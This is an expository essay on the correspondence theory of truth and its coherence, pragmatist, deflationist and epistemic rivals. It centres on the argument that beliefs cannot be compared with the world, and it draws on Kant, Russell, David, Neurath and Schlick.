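# Objections to the correspondence theory of truth, and the coherence, pragmatist and epistemic alternatives

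## What the correspondence theory says and what its rivals say instead

The correspondence theory of truth is the view that a belief or a statement is true when it corresponds to how the world is. If the belief that the cat is on the mat is true, it is true because the cat is on the mat. If the cat is in the garden, the belief is false, however good the reasons for holding it. Versions of the theory go back to Plato and Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* recounts that the idea attracted little argument for most of its history: Descartes thought it too clear for anyone to be ignorant of, Kant took it for granted, and even the pragmatist William James began from the dictionary's definition of truth as the agreement of our ideas with reality.

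Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can turn that definition into a theory that explains something. Critics object that nobody can check whether beliefs match the world without relying on other beliefs, that nothing settles which things our words refer to, and that "facts" do not exist independently of the sentences that state them. Some of these critics explain truth by how beliefs fit together or by what inquiry would confirm, while others doubt that it needs explaining.

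Philosophers call whatever is true or false a truthbearer, a term that leaves open what kind of thing it is. The same sentence can be true when one person utters it and false when another does. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth*, "I like chocolate" is true when Jack says it and false when Jill, who dislikes chocolate, does. The truthbearer here seems to be the proposition each of them expresses, rather than the sentence. A proposition is what a person says or believes, as distinct from the words or the state of mind that express it. An English speaker and a Norwegian who both say, in their own languages, that Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun utter two sentences but express one proposition.

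The word "belief" is also ambiguous. It can mean a person's state of believing or what the person believes, and only the latter is true or false. Someone can believe that a baby will be a boy or a girl without believing either that it will be a boy or that it will be a girl. The truth of the whole belief depends on the truth of its halves, though perhaps nobody believes either half, so there must be truthbearers that nobody believes. Propositions suit this role well, but critics object to abstract things with no place in space or time and ask when exactly two sentences express the same proposition. Much of the dispute about correspondence can proceed without settling these issues. However, a theory of truth for sentences need not compete with a theory of truth for propositions, so a philosopher may consistently hold a correspondence theory for sentences and a quite different view of truth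 for propositions.

In this debate, a fact is the part of reality to which a true belief is supposed to correspond, such as the cat's being on the mat. Correspondence theorists usually take this fact to consist of the cat, the mat and the relation of being on, joined together. It can't be just the cat, the mat or the pair of them, since both would still exist if the cat were under the table. Some philosophers doubt that the world contains any such facts.

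### The two standard definitions

Correspondence theorists state the idea precisely in two main ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence treats both as paradigms of the theory. In each, x stands for any truthbearer.

- The fact definition: x is true if and only if there is a fact to which x corresponds, and false if and only if there is no such fact.
- The state-of-affairs definition: x is true if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains, and false if and only if it corresponds to one that does not.

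A state of affairs is a way for things to be, and it obtains when things are that way. When the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true on both the fact definition and the state-of-affairs definition. It is true for the same reason, because those who prefer the state-of-affairs definition take a fact to be just a state of affairs that obtains. The two definitions explain falsehood differently. If the cat is in the garden, the belief that it is on the mat is false on the fact definition because it corresponds to no fact. On the state-of-affairs definition, the belief is false because it corresponds to a state of affairs, the cat's being on the mat, that exists but does not obtain.

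In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) gave the classic argument for doing without such items. Othello wrongly believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. If his belief were a relation to a single object, Desdemona's love for Cassio, that object would have to exist, and the belief would then be true. Russell concluded that the belief instead relates Othello to three separate things in a particular order: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. It is true if loving unites Desdemona and Cassio in the same order, and false if it does not, so nothing in the world has to correspond to a false belief. Russell conceded that logic alone cannot refute the rival view, which accepts "objective falsehoods", but he thought it should be avoided if possible.

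Defining truth and falsehood by facts alone is economical, but it creates problems. A table corresponds to no fact, so the definition as it stands makes tables false. One can restrict it to propositions or sentences, but some philosophers worry that nobody can say what a proposition or a declarative sentence is without mentioning truth and falsehood, which would make the definition circular. Disjunctions raise another problem. If the cat is in the garden, the belief that it is on the mat or in the garden is true, but half of it is false, and it is unclear what the corresponding fact consists of. A defender of states of affairs can answer that it is a compound of one state of affairs that obtains and one that does not. A defender of facts cannot give this answer, because the definition includes nothing that fails to obtain. However, the state-of-affairs definition implies that reality includes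 the cat's being on the mat, the cat's being on the moon and every other way the cat is not. Most of the objections in the literature concern the account of truth that the two definitions share, so where falsehood is not the issue, both can safely be shortened to "truth is correspondence to a fact".

Neither definition explains what correspondence is. Richard Kirkham, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth, correspondence theory of* (1998), treats "corresponds to" as a placeholder that each theorist fills with some familiar relation. For a belief, the relation is being a belief *that* something is so; for a sentence, it is saying or meaning that something is so. On this reading, the theory needs no relation between mind and world beyond the one that already holds when a thought is about a cat. How much this helps the theory depends on whether anyone can explain how thoughts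 and words come to be about things.

### The equivalence schema

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts a weaker principle, the equivalence schema:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

Filling both gaps with the same sentence gives a claim that is hard to deny, such as "the proposition that the cat is on the mat is true if and only if the cat is on the mat". The logician Alfred Tarski held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply every instance of a version of this schema for sentences. The schema is not itself a correspondence definition of truth, because the letter p only marks a place for a sentence. The x of the two definitions ranges over things, so adding "for every x" in front produces a general claim about all truths. Much of the disagreement between correspondence theorists and deflationists is over whether a theory of truth must provide such a general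 claim.

The schema is weak, but it constrains every other theory. If being true is the same as having some property N, then the schema requires that the proposition that the cat is on the mat has N if and only if the cat is on the mat. The correspondence theory meets this condition easily, since there is a fact of the cat's being on the mat just when the cat is on the mat. If N is coherence with a set of beliefs, it is less clear why the condition should hold. The proposition might fit somebody's beliefs perfectly while the cat is in the garden, or the cat might be on the mat with nobody believing it. A coherence theorist has to deny that such cases are possible, at least for the right set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence concludes that the coherence theorist must then let what we believe largely determine the facts. Any theory that explains truth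 by justification must meet the same condition.

### Three questions about truth

People who ask "What is truth?" may want to know any of three things. The first is the nature of truth, or what being true consists in. The second is a test of truth, a possibly fallible mark by which we can tell which beliefs are true. The third is what we do when we call something true. Often we are agreeing with a speaker or conceding a point. Sometimes we vouch for a claim we have not heard, as when someone says that Bill's next statement will be true.

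Russell insisted on keeping the first two questions apart, and thought that confusing them would answer neither. His example was the death of Charles I. Someone who believes that the king died on the scaffold believes truly because of what happened in 1649, and someone who believes that he died in bed believes falsely, however vivid the belief and however careful the research behind it. Inspecting the belief will not reveal whether it is true. Similarly, turning litmus paper red is a test for being an acid, but it is not what being an acid consists in.

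The distinction matters here because several arguments against correspondence draw conclusions about the nature of truth from claims about how we test for it. One starts from the premise that only a belief can justify another belief, so justification must be a matter of how beliefs cohere. It adds the premise that a fully justified belief is true, and concludes that truth is coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) attributes an argument along these lines to the American idealist Brand Blanshard, in work from 1939. The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. They would show that full coherence guarantees truth, which would make it an excellent test, but even an excellent test of a property can be something other than that property. Russell himself considered coherence an important test once we already know some truths. According to the Stanford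 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most present-day coherence theorists of justification either favour correspondence as the account of truth or take the notion of truth for granted.

Not every such argument should be dismissed as a confusion, though. Russell noted that some philosophers had abandoned the correspondence theory because they felt that, if truth consisted in a relation to something outside thought, we could never know when our thoughts were true. This is a worry about how we test for truth. It becomes an objection to the theory's account of what truth is if one adds the premise that we must be able to recognise truth at least sometimes. That premise has some plausibility, and a philosopher who accepts it has a reason to connect the nature of truth closely with the test for it, but the premise needs its own argument.

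Ingthorsson (2019), in *There's No Truth-Theory Like the Correspondence Theory*, goes much further and argues that most supposed rivals answer different questions and are compatible with correspondence, once we remove any denial of an objective reality. That seems right about much of the writing on coherence or usefulness, but it cannot be right about everyone. Some coherence theorists meant their account as an answer to the first question, and deflationists deny that the first question has the kind of answer correspondence theorists are looking for.

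### Four other answers

The coherence theory is one of the main alternatives to the correspondence theory as an account of what truth is. Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if and only if it fits into a coherent system of beliefs, and they usually require a tighter fit than mere consistency. Truth is then a relation among beliefs, and the theorist must explain which beliefs belong to the system.

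Pragmatists explain truth by its role in inquiry and action. Charles Sanders Peirce held that true beliefs are those that would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry, while William James stressed that true beliefs are useful in practice and don't conflict with later experience.

In 1981, Hilary Putnam proposed the ideal-justification account, which identifies what is true with what we would be justified in believing under ideal conditions for inquiry. Our actual conditions only approximate the ideal, so a belief we have excellent grounds for today may still be false.

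Deflationists reply that truth has no nature for a theory to uncover beyond what the equivalence schema captures. The word "true" is a convenience that lets a speaker endorse, all at once, everything that someone has said.

The pragmatist and ideal-justification accounts of truth are epistemic, meaning that they explain truth by what people can justify, verify or come to agree on through inquiry. A coherence theory is also epistemic when its author takes coherence to be what justifies beliefs. Deflationism is not epistemic, and a deflationist can reject correspondence without tying truth to knowledge instead.

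### Realism about truth, bivalence and the mind-independent world

Realism about truth is the view that a proposition can be true even if nobody could ever know it. One example is the claim that there is uranium in a region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect before the universe ends. A realist accepts that this claim could be true. A verificationist, who identifies truth with the possibility of verification, has no grounds for calling it either true or false.

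For that reason Michael Dummett made bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, the mark of realism. Rejecting bivalence is harder than it looks. By the law of excluded middle, either there is uranium in the region or there is not. By the equivalence schema, either the proposition that there is uranium there is true or its negation is. If a proposition is false when its negation is true, then the original proposition is either true or false. An opponent of bivalence who keeps the schema therefore has to revise either the logic or this account of falsehood. Dummett and Crispin Wright worked out such positions in detail and found that they needed a non-classical logic.

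Bivalence and realism about truth are different principles. Aristotle considered the idea that a prediction of a sea battle tomorrow is not yet true or false. That idea doesn't depend on limits to knowledge, since by tomorrow night everyone may know whether the battle took place. Conversely, someone who thought that inquiry could in principle settle every question would keep bivalence while denying that any truth is unknowable. The correspondence definitions also differ on bivalence. The fact definition implies it, because it counts whatever is not true as false, while the state-of-affairs definition allows for a truthbearer that corresponds to no state of affairs and so is neither true nor false.

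The correspondence theory is often paired with a further claim, that the world exists independently of minds. The modern dispute began around 1900, when Russell and G. E. Moore at Cambridge broke with the British idealists, who held that reality is fundamentally mental or spiritual. In *The Nature of Truth* (1906), the idealist Harold Joachim defended a coherence theory and made correspondence to fact a main target of his attack on realism. By about 1910, Russell and Moore were advocating correspondence as part of their defence of a mind-independent world, and the two views have seemed like a single position ever since.

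The correspondence theory is logically separate from the view that the world is independent of minds. The clearest example is the Cambridge idealist J. M. E. McTaggart, who believed that the universe consists solely of minds and their perceptions. Yet *Review of J. M. E. McTaggart, The Nature of Existence* (Blanshard, 1922) reports that he also held that a belief is true if it corresponds to the particular fact it is about, and false if it corresponds to no fact, which is the fact definition of truth. These views are consistent. Whether someone is in pain is a fact about a mind, and another person can still be wrong about it. More generally, Ingthorsson points out that an idealist can distinguish what the mental world is really like from what someone thinks it is like, and that correspondence requires only this distinction. Kirkham observes that the word "obtains" does not imply obtaining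 independently of minds.

A realist also need not accept the correspondence theory. A deflationist can believe that there were mountains before there were minds, and that there would have been mountains had no minds ever appeared. The schema then allows the deflationist to call these beliefs true without saying anything about correspondence. Around 1900, Russell and Moore were already firm realists, but they thought that a true proposition simply *is* a fact and does not correspond to one, and Moore regarded the correspondence theory as a source of idealism. They gave up this view largely because they could no longer see what a false proposition would be.

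A successful attack on the correspondence theory would not by itself show that the world depends on us, and the theory could still be true if idealism were proved. Realists nonetheless often profess the theory, as Putnam remarked. Part of the reason is that they usually believe both that the world exists independently of us and that our thoughts and words are about that world. An account of how a word such as "cat" refers to cats would supply much of what a correspondence theorist needs.

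## The argument that we cannot compare our beliefs with the world

If truth is a match between a belief and the world, finding out whether a belief is true seems to require comparing the two. Critics object that nobody can do this, because whatever we learn about the world is itself another belief. This objection may have done more than any other to turn philosophers against the correspondence theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory. Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, finds versions of the objection in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and in Frege, Dewey, Putnam and Donald Davidson, among others.

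### Kant's circle

Immanuel Kant's version appears in the *Jäsche Logic* (1800), a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on his behalf. Kant calls a truthbearer a "cognition", which here means a judgment. He begins from the usual definition of truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object. But we can compare the object with our cognition only by cognizing the object, which produces another cognition. For example, someone who looks to check their belief that the cat is on the mat forms another judgment that the cat is on the mat. Our cognition therefore ends up confirming itself, which Kant calls "far short of being sufficient for truth".

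The ancients called this circle a *diallelus*. Kant reports that the sceptics compared it to a man making a statement in court and calling a witness whom nobody knows. The witness then tries to establish his credibility by insisting that the man who called him is honest.

On its own, this reasoning leads to scepticism, not to a new theory of truth. It would show that if truth is agreement with an object, nobody can establish which cognitions are true. A sceptic can accept this and keep the definition. David (2016), in *Anti-Realism*, points out that a critic of correspondence needs a further premise, that knowledge of the world is possible. The critic can then argue that truth is not correspondence, because correspondence would make such knowledge impossible. The premise is modest, since it doesn't require that anyone actually knows anything about the world. David does not challenge it, because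 the dispute between realists and their opponents does not depend on it.

Someone who accepts that premise can still avoid scepticism without giving up correspondence. Vanzo describes philosophers who responded to the argument in different ways. Sextus accepted its sceptical conclusion. Putnam found the conclusion unacceptable and blamed the correspondence theory. Berkeley instead blamed the assumption that the things we perceive exist independently of minds. If those things consist of ideas, we can know them without stepping outside ourselves.

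Kant probably did not intend the circle as a reason to give up the definition, although many scholars have read him that way. Vanzo counts at least eleven sentences in Kant's works and lectures from 1781 onwards that define truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object. The *Jäsche Logic* calls this a "nominal" definition, which in Kant's usage is a correct definition that does not enable us to tell whether a given thing falls under it. On Vanzo's reading, Kant thought that we can compare judgments about objects in space and time with those objects, because such objects depend on our minds and are not things in themselves. We do so by checking whether other judgments support the judgment in question, where these other judgments are prompted by the senses and fit the general laws of experience, such as the law that every change has a cause. The critics' complaint is that checking a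 judgment against other judgments is not comparing it with its object.

### From a grey shirt to a comparison

Kant's passage and the many later versions of its argument do not explain why a theory of what truth *is* should commit anyone to making comparisons. David supplies the missing steps. Suppose Jack knows that his shirt is grey.

1. Jack knows that his shirt is grey only if he knows that his belief that it is grey is true.
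2. If truth is correspondence with reality, he knows that this belief is true only if he knows that it corresponds with reality.
3. So if truth is correspondence with reality, Jack knows that his shirt is grey only if he knows that his belief corresponds with reality.
4. He knows that his belief corresponds with reality only if he has compared it with reality.
5. So if truth is correspondence with reality, Jack knows that his shirt is grey only if he has compared his belief with reality.

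If nobody can compare a belief with reality, it follows on the correspondence theory that nobody can know even the colour of a shirt. The reasoning is valid, since lines 3 and 5 follow from the lines before them. A defender of correspondence therefore has to reject one of the three premises or the claim that comparison is impossible, and David finds fault with all four.

The opening premise is that to know something, one must know that one's belief about it is true. This is much stronger than the claim it resembles, that knowledge requires truth. If Jack knows that his shirt is grey, his belief must be true, but it does not follow that he must know that it is true, or even have considered the matter. Small children and some animals know things about their surroundings without having the concepts to form beliefs about their own beliefs. Adults have the concepts but seldom use them when they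 look at a shirt. Even someone who learns the colour from a reliable friend relies on the premise that the friend's belief is true, not on a premise about their own belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests that the requirement may come from confusing what it takes to know something with what it takes to know that one knows it. The requirement also leads to an infinite regress, because knowing that a belief is true is a further piece of knowledge, so Jack would have to know that his belief about that is true, and so on.

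A critic can drop this premise and still object to the correspondence theory. Some people do ask whether their beliefs are true, and it would be a problem for the theory if it implied that they could never find out. The objection then depends on the other two premises.

One step in the argument goes from knowing that a belief is true to knowing that it corresponds with reality, on the ground that truth is correspondence. David calls this a fallacy. Water is H2O, but people knew that they were drinking water long before anyone knew that they were drinking H2O. By the critic's reasoning, nobody knew until fairly recently that the Nile contained water. Even if being true and corresponding with reality are the same property, a person can know that a belief is true without knowing that it corresponds with reality.

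The same premise rests on a confusion between what truth is and how we test for it. We can tell that a liquid is water by tasting it or asking someone reliable, without analysing it. Likewise, the correspondence theory leaves open how we find out what is true. David finds the confusion already in Kant's phrase "to count as true", which can mean either that a cognition *is* true according to the definition or that we rationally *believe* it to be true. The definition supports the claim about agreement only in the first sense, while the difficulty about comparing concerns only the second.

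David admits that the analogy with water is imperfect. Chemical analysis is at least one good way to identify water, whereas nobody seems to discover truths by looking for correspondence. A critic might respond that an adequate definition must lead to some way of finding out whether it applies. But the people who have reason to accept that requirement are mainly verificationists, pragmatists and others who already oppose realism, so a critic who relies on it assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

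Jack can also learn that his belief is true in a more ordinary way. He looks and comes to know that his shirt is grey. He then reflects that he believes this, and infers by the equivalence schema that his belief is true. If he has also learned that truth is correspondence, he can infer that his belief corresponds with reality. He has not compared his belief with anything, so the premise that such knowledge requires a comparison is also false.

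Jack's inference assumes that he knows the colour of his shirt, so it would not reassure anyone who doubted that. It only needs to answer the critic's claim that the correspondence theory puts an obstacle in the way of knowledge. If Jack can know the colour by looking, before anyone mentions truth, then the theory gives him nothing more to do. If he can't, the reason has nothing to do with the theory of truth.

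David grants that people sometimes gain knowledge by comparing, as when they check beliefs they already have. Jack would do this if he had dressed in the dark and then took the shirt to a window. The argument treats all knowledge as the result of such checks, whereas perception and inference mostly form new beliefs rather than test old ones. Still, checking matters a great deal in science and in court, and it would be serious if no check ever compared a belief with the thing itself.

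### Whether comparison is impossible

The claim that comparison is impossible seems to rest on a general principle that we can never compare two things, only our cognitions of them. David shows that this principle cannot be right as it stands, because it would apply to cognitions too. To compare his thought of the shirt with his thought of a paint sample, Jack would need a thought about each of those thoughts. He could not compare these directly either, so he would need further thoughts about them, and so on. If the principle were true, nobody could compare any two things, including two beliefs.

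The critic therefore has to restrict the principle to things that are not themselves cognitions. A weaker principle then seems safe, that Jack can compare his belief with the shirt only by using a further cognition, a cognition of the shirt. David is willing to grant this for the sake of argument. On this principle, Jack makes the comparison by looking at the shirt and forming a judgment about it. It does not follow that he compares his belief with that judgment *instead of* with the shirt. A carpenter can measure a table only by using a ruler, but still measures the table. To get from "only by means of a cognition" to "only with a cognition", the critic needs a further reason. Kant's passage does not supply one, because the fact that the object is outside us and the cognition inside us explains only why we need to look, not why looking would fail.

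The Australian philosopher David Stove had a low opinion of this step. In 1985 he held a competition to find the worst argument in the world, with half the marks for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, reports that Stove gave the prize to his own entry, the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our forms of perception and understanding, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves. Stove parodied this by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat them as they are in themselves.

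The parody refutes anyone who concludes that we never reach the world simply because we use our minds, but it does not refute a critic who has a particular reason to distrust the means we use. Franklin allows that there may be a real problem about how to get beyond one's own perspective, but he objects to concluding immediately that there is no way to do it.

Alston (1979), in *Yes, Virginia, There Is a Real World*, attacks the image of a mind shut up inside its own thoughts. A belief counts as knowledge only if it conforms to what it is about, he argues, so whenever we know something about the world, however we came to know it, we already have some access to what is outside our thoughts. He is answering an argument, which he draws from the pragmatist Richard Rorty, that we could not tell whether any statement matched the facts without some points of direct and certain access to them. Alston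 replies that this argument assumes a statement could meet every proper standard of justification while we had no reason at all to think it true. A realist will deny that such standards are proper, because justification is supposed to make truth considerably more probable. Alston's reply shows that the critic has assumed, without argument, that our standards might not make truth probable, though it does not prove that they do.

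### A check of one model against another

A more careful version of the objection tries to supply the missing reason by looking at how people check something against reality. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of someone who says that a drawing of a face has a scar on the left side, but that in reality the scar is on the right. "Reality" here is what the speaker sees, and seeing is a model that the brain has built. In a discussion of the psychology of perception, the same speaker might say that two colours look the same but are in reality different. Now vision is the model being tested, and "reality" means the readings of instruments that measure how surfaces reflect light. Those instruments rest on theories of optics. The post argues that in each case we check one model against another that nobody is questioning at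 the time, and that even pointing at the Sun to explain the word "Sun" only pairs a verbal model with a visual one.

This improves on Kant's passage because it explains why comparing our beliefs with the world seems so ordinary. We overlook the second model because we trust it. It is also right that any model can be questioned, even one that served as the standard in an earlier inquiry.

It does not follow that the comparison involves only models. The speaker uses vision to find out where the scar is, and the scar is on a face, not on a visual model. In the example of the colours, when the instruments show that vision was wrong, they show that it was wrong about the surfaces. If the comparison were only between two models, the readings would show only that vision and the instruments disagree, and nothing would make one of them mistaken. A reader's comment beneath the post adds that correspondence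 can pass along a chain. If the visual model matches the face and the drawing matches the visual model, then the drawing matches the face, whether or not anyone can prove that the visual model does.

A correspondence theorist may explain the link between model and world by causation: we have a model of the Sun because the Sun acted on us. The post's author answers that the Sun also acted on Ptolemy, whose beliefs about its motion were wrong. Causes, unlike representations, cannot be correct or incorrect, so the theorist has to separate the causal connections that produce accurate beliefs from those that do not. The author argues that this would again require access to the world without models. The Ptolemy example shows that being caused by an object is not enough to make a belief about it true. But the demand for access without models again confuses a definition with a procedure. Some causal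 connections can produce accurate beliefs and others inaccurate ones, even if we cannot always tell which are which. Franklin gives the example of a pocket calculator, which displays 4 for 2 + 2 because of its wiring. Its makers wired it that way because 2 + 2 is 4, so the display still depends on the arithmetic, through the wiring.

The post also rejects coherence as a replacement for correspondence. If coherence were enough for truth, someone floating in a void with perfectly consistent hallucinations would possess the truth, and truth would no longer depend on the world. The post settles on practical success instead, arguing that action tests a model against the world itself. But another comment points out that we learn whether an action has succeeded by perceiving the result. This test therefore also seems to compare one model, the expected outcome, with another, the outcome as we perceive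 it. So if our reliance on perception is a problem for correspondence, appealing to practical success doesn't avoid it.

### From what we can know to what truth is

Even if we can never know that a proposition corresponds to reality, we cannot infer that it does not, or that truth is something other than correspondence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* makes this reply to the logical positivists Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel, who argued for the coherence theory from the claim that we cannot get outside our beliefs. It then describes how a coherence theorist, such as James Young in 1995, might complete the argument with a view about meaning.

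On this view, a proposition is true under the conditions in which speakers make a practice of asserting it. They can do so only under conditions that they can recognise as justifying it. Since they cannot get outside their beliefs, the only such conditions they can recognise are those in which the proposition coheres with those beliefs. So a proposition is true when it coheres with their beliefs. Unlike Kant's circle, this argument reaches a conclusion about the nature of truth, but it also assumes a good deal more. A detective who has strong evidence against the butler will say that the butler did it, and everyone involved understands that the detective may be justified and wrong. That is a reason to distinguish the conditions for asserting something from the conditions for its truth. A coherence theorist can reply, for instance, that truth requires coherence with a better set of beliefs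 than the detective's. But the argument now depends mostly on the theory of meaning, and the impossibility of comparison is only one of its premises.

Alston describes another way critics argue from the claim that we cannot compare our beliefs with the world to the rejection of the correspondence theory. They reason that if nobody could ever tell whether a statement matches reality, it is empty or meaningless to suppose that it does. Alston argues that this verificationism about meaning fails because we can hardly ever test a statement without relying on other statements. With suitable additions, even a meaningless sentence can contribute to a testable prediction, so contributing to one does not show that a sentence is meaningful.

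Pragmatists have a reply that does not depend on a theory of meaning. Kaspers (2022), in *Alethic pluralism for pragmatists*, follows Douglas McDermid in presenting the comparison objection as the claim that there is no use in aiming at a target if we can never find out whether we have hit it. Rorty suggested that the gods might be amused to watch our predictions improve while our picture of the world got worse. He argued that a person who doubts a belief can only ask whether it is adequately justified. Deciding what is true is then the same activity as deciding what is justified, and a distinction that does not affect practice should not matter to philosophy.

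Rorty asks why anyone should care about a property that plays no part in how we assess beliefs, and replying that a definition need not provide a procedure does not answer him. Huw Price, another pragmatist, answered the question in 2003 by imagining a community whose members care only about being justified. If two of them hold contradictory opinions, each with good grounds, neither has any reason to be troubled by the disagreement, since both have what they want. Once they care about truth, they know that at least one of them is wrong, and each gains a reason to find out why the other disagrees. So aiming at truth does change what people do. Price's example supports a standard beyond each person's own justification, but it leaves open whether meeting that standard consists in correspondence. Kaspers thinks pragmatists should accept that it does in some fields, such as science.

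### Whether coherence is any easier to check

Most critics who reject correspondence because we cannot check for it propose an alternative, and it is fair to ask whether we can check for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on correspondence questions why it should be easier to find out whether a belief coheres with all of one's other beliefs than whether it corresponds to a fact. Nobody can list all of their beliefs. Even if someone could, testing them for consistency alone would be much harder than looking at a shirt to check a belief about it. If the beliefs are built from only 100 simple sentences, there are 2^100 possible combinations of true and false, which is more than a million trillion trillion. Logicians have faster methods than checking every combination, but no known method is fast in every case.

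Apart from the problem of scale, Jack can find out whether his belief about the shirt fits with the rest only if he knows what else he believes, and people are sometimes wrong about that. So he has to rely on a cognition of his beliefs. If relying on a cognition of the shirt means that he never really compares anything with the shirt, then relying on a cognition of his beliefs should mean that he never really compares anything with them. The critic can reply that we know our own beliefs directly. But the fit between beliefs is not itself a belief. Jack has to find out about it, and he can wrongly think that two of his beliefs support each other.

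Accounts that explain truth by ideal justification seem to face at least as much difficulty, because nobody is in ideal conditions to check which beliefs those conditions would justify. A theory of truth also applies to claims about itself, but this makes no difference. If a proposition is true because it coheres with a set of beliefs, then the claim that it coheres is true because that claim also coheres, and so on. The encyclopedia's entry on coherence calls this regress harmless and notes that the correspondence theory generates a similar one.

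This comparison of the theories is of limited use because it does not show that anyone can check for correspondence, and both theories may be bad. A coherence theorist can also reply that we can check a belief against a few related beliefs, whereas we cannot check for correspondence even a little. But this reply assumes that we cannot compare beliefs with the world, which still needs an argument. Deflationists avoid the problem altogether because they do not identify truth with any property that we would have to check for.

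### What survives

Davidson's later view suggests that an opponent of the correspondence theory need not rely on the objection that we cannot compare our beliefs with the world. *The Concept of Truth* (Glanzberg, 2018) recounts that Davidson endorsed a version of the theory at one point and later emphatically rejected it. Yet in remarks from 1987, which a contributor quotes in the online discussion *Davidson A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (2019), he also withdrew the complaint that we could never tell whether our beliefs correspond to reality. He had come to think this complaint "at best misleading" because nobody had ever explained what such a correspondence could consist in. If that is right, the theory has a problem even before we ask whether we can check our beliefs against reality.

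Scepticism also survives, and Franklin concedes that the traditional sceptic has a much better argument than the one Stove ridiculed. The traditional sceptic argues that nothing in our experience distinguishes the true from the false. Jack's experience might be the same if a demon were deceiving him about his shirt. But a sceptic can raise the problem without using the word "true", by asking how Jack knows that his shirt is grey. A deflationist who thinks that shirts exist independently of minds has to answer that question as much as a correspondence theorist does. Epistemic accounts of truth promise an answer because they tie truth to what we can justify. By the equivalence schema, they must then make the colour of the shirt depend on what people could justify about it. Someone who sees no other way to avoid scepticism may accept that consequence. Franklin mentions one alternative, arguing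 that a real world is the best explanation of our experience.

Kant's example of the witness in court also raises a problem that none of these replies solves. A witness whom nobody knows adds nothing to the statement he supports. In Vanzo's reconstruction, the crucial premise is that whatever we use to check a belief needs justification as much as the belief itself. Seeing the shirt by the window would then give Jack no better reason to think it grey than he had in the dark. That is hard to believe, and a critic who accepts the premise has to explain why perception adds so little. The usual explanation is that only a belief can justify another belief, so an experience cannot justify anything until we have turned it into a belief.

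## Whether only a belief can justify a belief

If seeing the shirt by the window gives Jack a reason to think it is grey, then something other than a belief can justify a belief, and the argument that we cannot compare our beliefs with the world is much weaker. In the early 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists led by Moritz Schlick, disagreed about whether observation can justify beliefs in this way.

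The Vienna Circle hoped to express all the sciences in one language, but its members disagreed about protocol sentences, which record observations. Rudolf Carnap thought that these sentences need no verification and that scientists test everything else against them.

### Neurath's sorting machine

In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) denied that any sentence has this privilege. In his example of a complete protocol sentence, Otto's protocol at 3:17 records that at 3:16 Otto said to himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room, perceived by Otto. The sentence names a person and mentions perceiving, but otherwise it is a factual claim like any other. It can be false because Otto may have misperceived, misremembered, or written it down to amuse himself.

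Neurath then imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon records with his left hand that the only thing in the room was a table he perceived, and with his right that the only thing was a bird. Scientists cannot keep both protocols, so they must drop at least one, even if nobody can tell which. Neurath sees no reason why it should matter how long a contradiction takes to find. If we may drop a protocol because it directly contradicts another, we may also drop one because a long argument shows that it conflicts with accepted laws.

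In general, Neurath compares each new sentence with the system of sentences we already have. If they conflict, we can discard the sentence, as we would discard the claim that African lions sing only in major scales, or we can change the system to make room for it. He pictures a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever a protocol sentence contradicts the sentences already built into it. Someone must then replace the protocol or rebuild the machine, and it makes no difference whose protocol it was. Neurath may drop one of his own protocols in favour of one of Kalon's. When Robinson Crusoe reads his notes from yesterday, he depends on a record and a shared language, just as he would if Friday had written them.

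Most of this is convincing as an account of how other evidence can overrule an observation report. Laboratories often discard readings. But it does not follow that observation gives no support. A fallible witness's testimony is still evidence, and Kalon's two pages are puzzling only because we normally take a protocol as some evidence for what it reports. Neurath also does not explain what makes it right to write a particular protocol, since the machine only detects contradictions among the sentences people put into it. Carnap identified this problem in Paris in 1935. Jeffrey reports in *Philosophical Essays, Early and Late* that Carnap told a congress there that confirmation involves both formulating an observation and confronting statements with each other, and warned philosophers not to forget the observation.

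### Schlick's fairy tale and the guidebook

Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, took Neurath to have revived the coherence theory of truth. Neurath's article gives some support for this reading, though little of it is about truth. Neurath remarks that once we have adjusted the system to fit a new sentence, the sentence "would then be called 'true'".

Schlick argued that if truth is agreement among statements, agreement can only mean that they do not contradict each other. That may be enough in pure geometry, where we choose the axioms ourselves, but elsewhere it would make a consistent fairy tale as true as a chemistry textbook. Schlick could set his tale on a distant star, where nobody's observations would conflict with it. Even if it conflicted with what chemists say, he could equally well demand that they change their statements to fit his. To prevent this, one has to say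 which statements must stay fixed, and Schlick thought that depends on where a statement came from. Coherence had seemed sufficient to its defenders only because they were thinking of the statements of science, which already derive from experience.

A fairy tale can be consistent, which is a fair objection to consistency as a standard of justification. Adding protocol sentences, which report observations, does not answer it, since a storyteller can write that Otto perceived a dragon. The storyteller's sentence differs from a real protocol because nobody made the observation. Whether the objection also defeats a coherence theory of truth depends on which beliefs the theorist includes in the coherent set.

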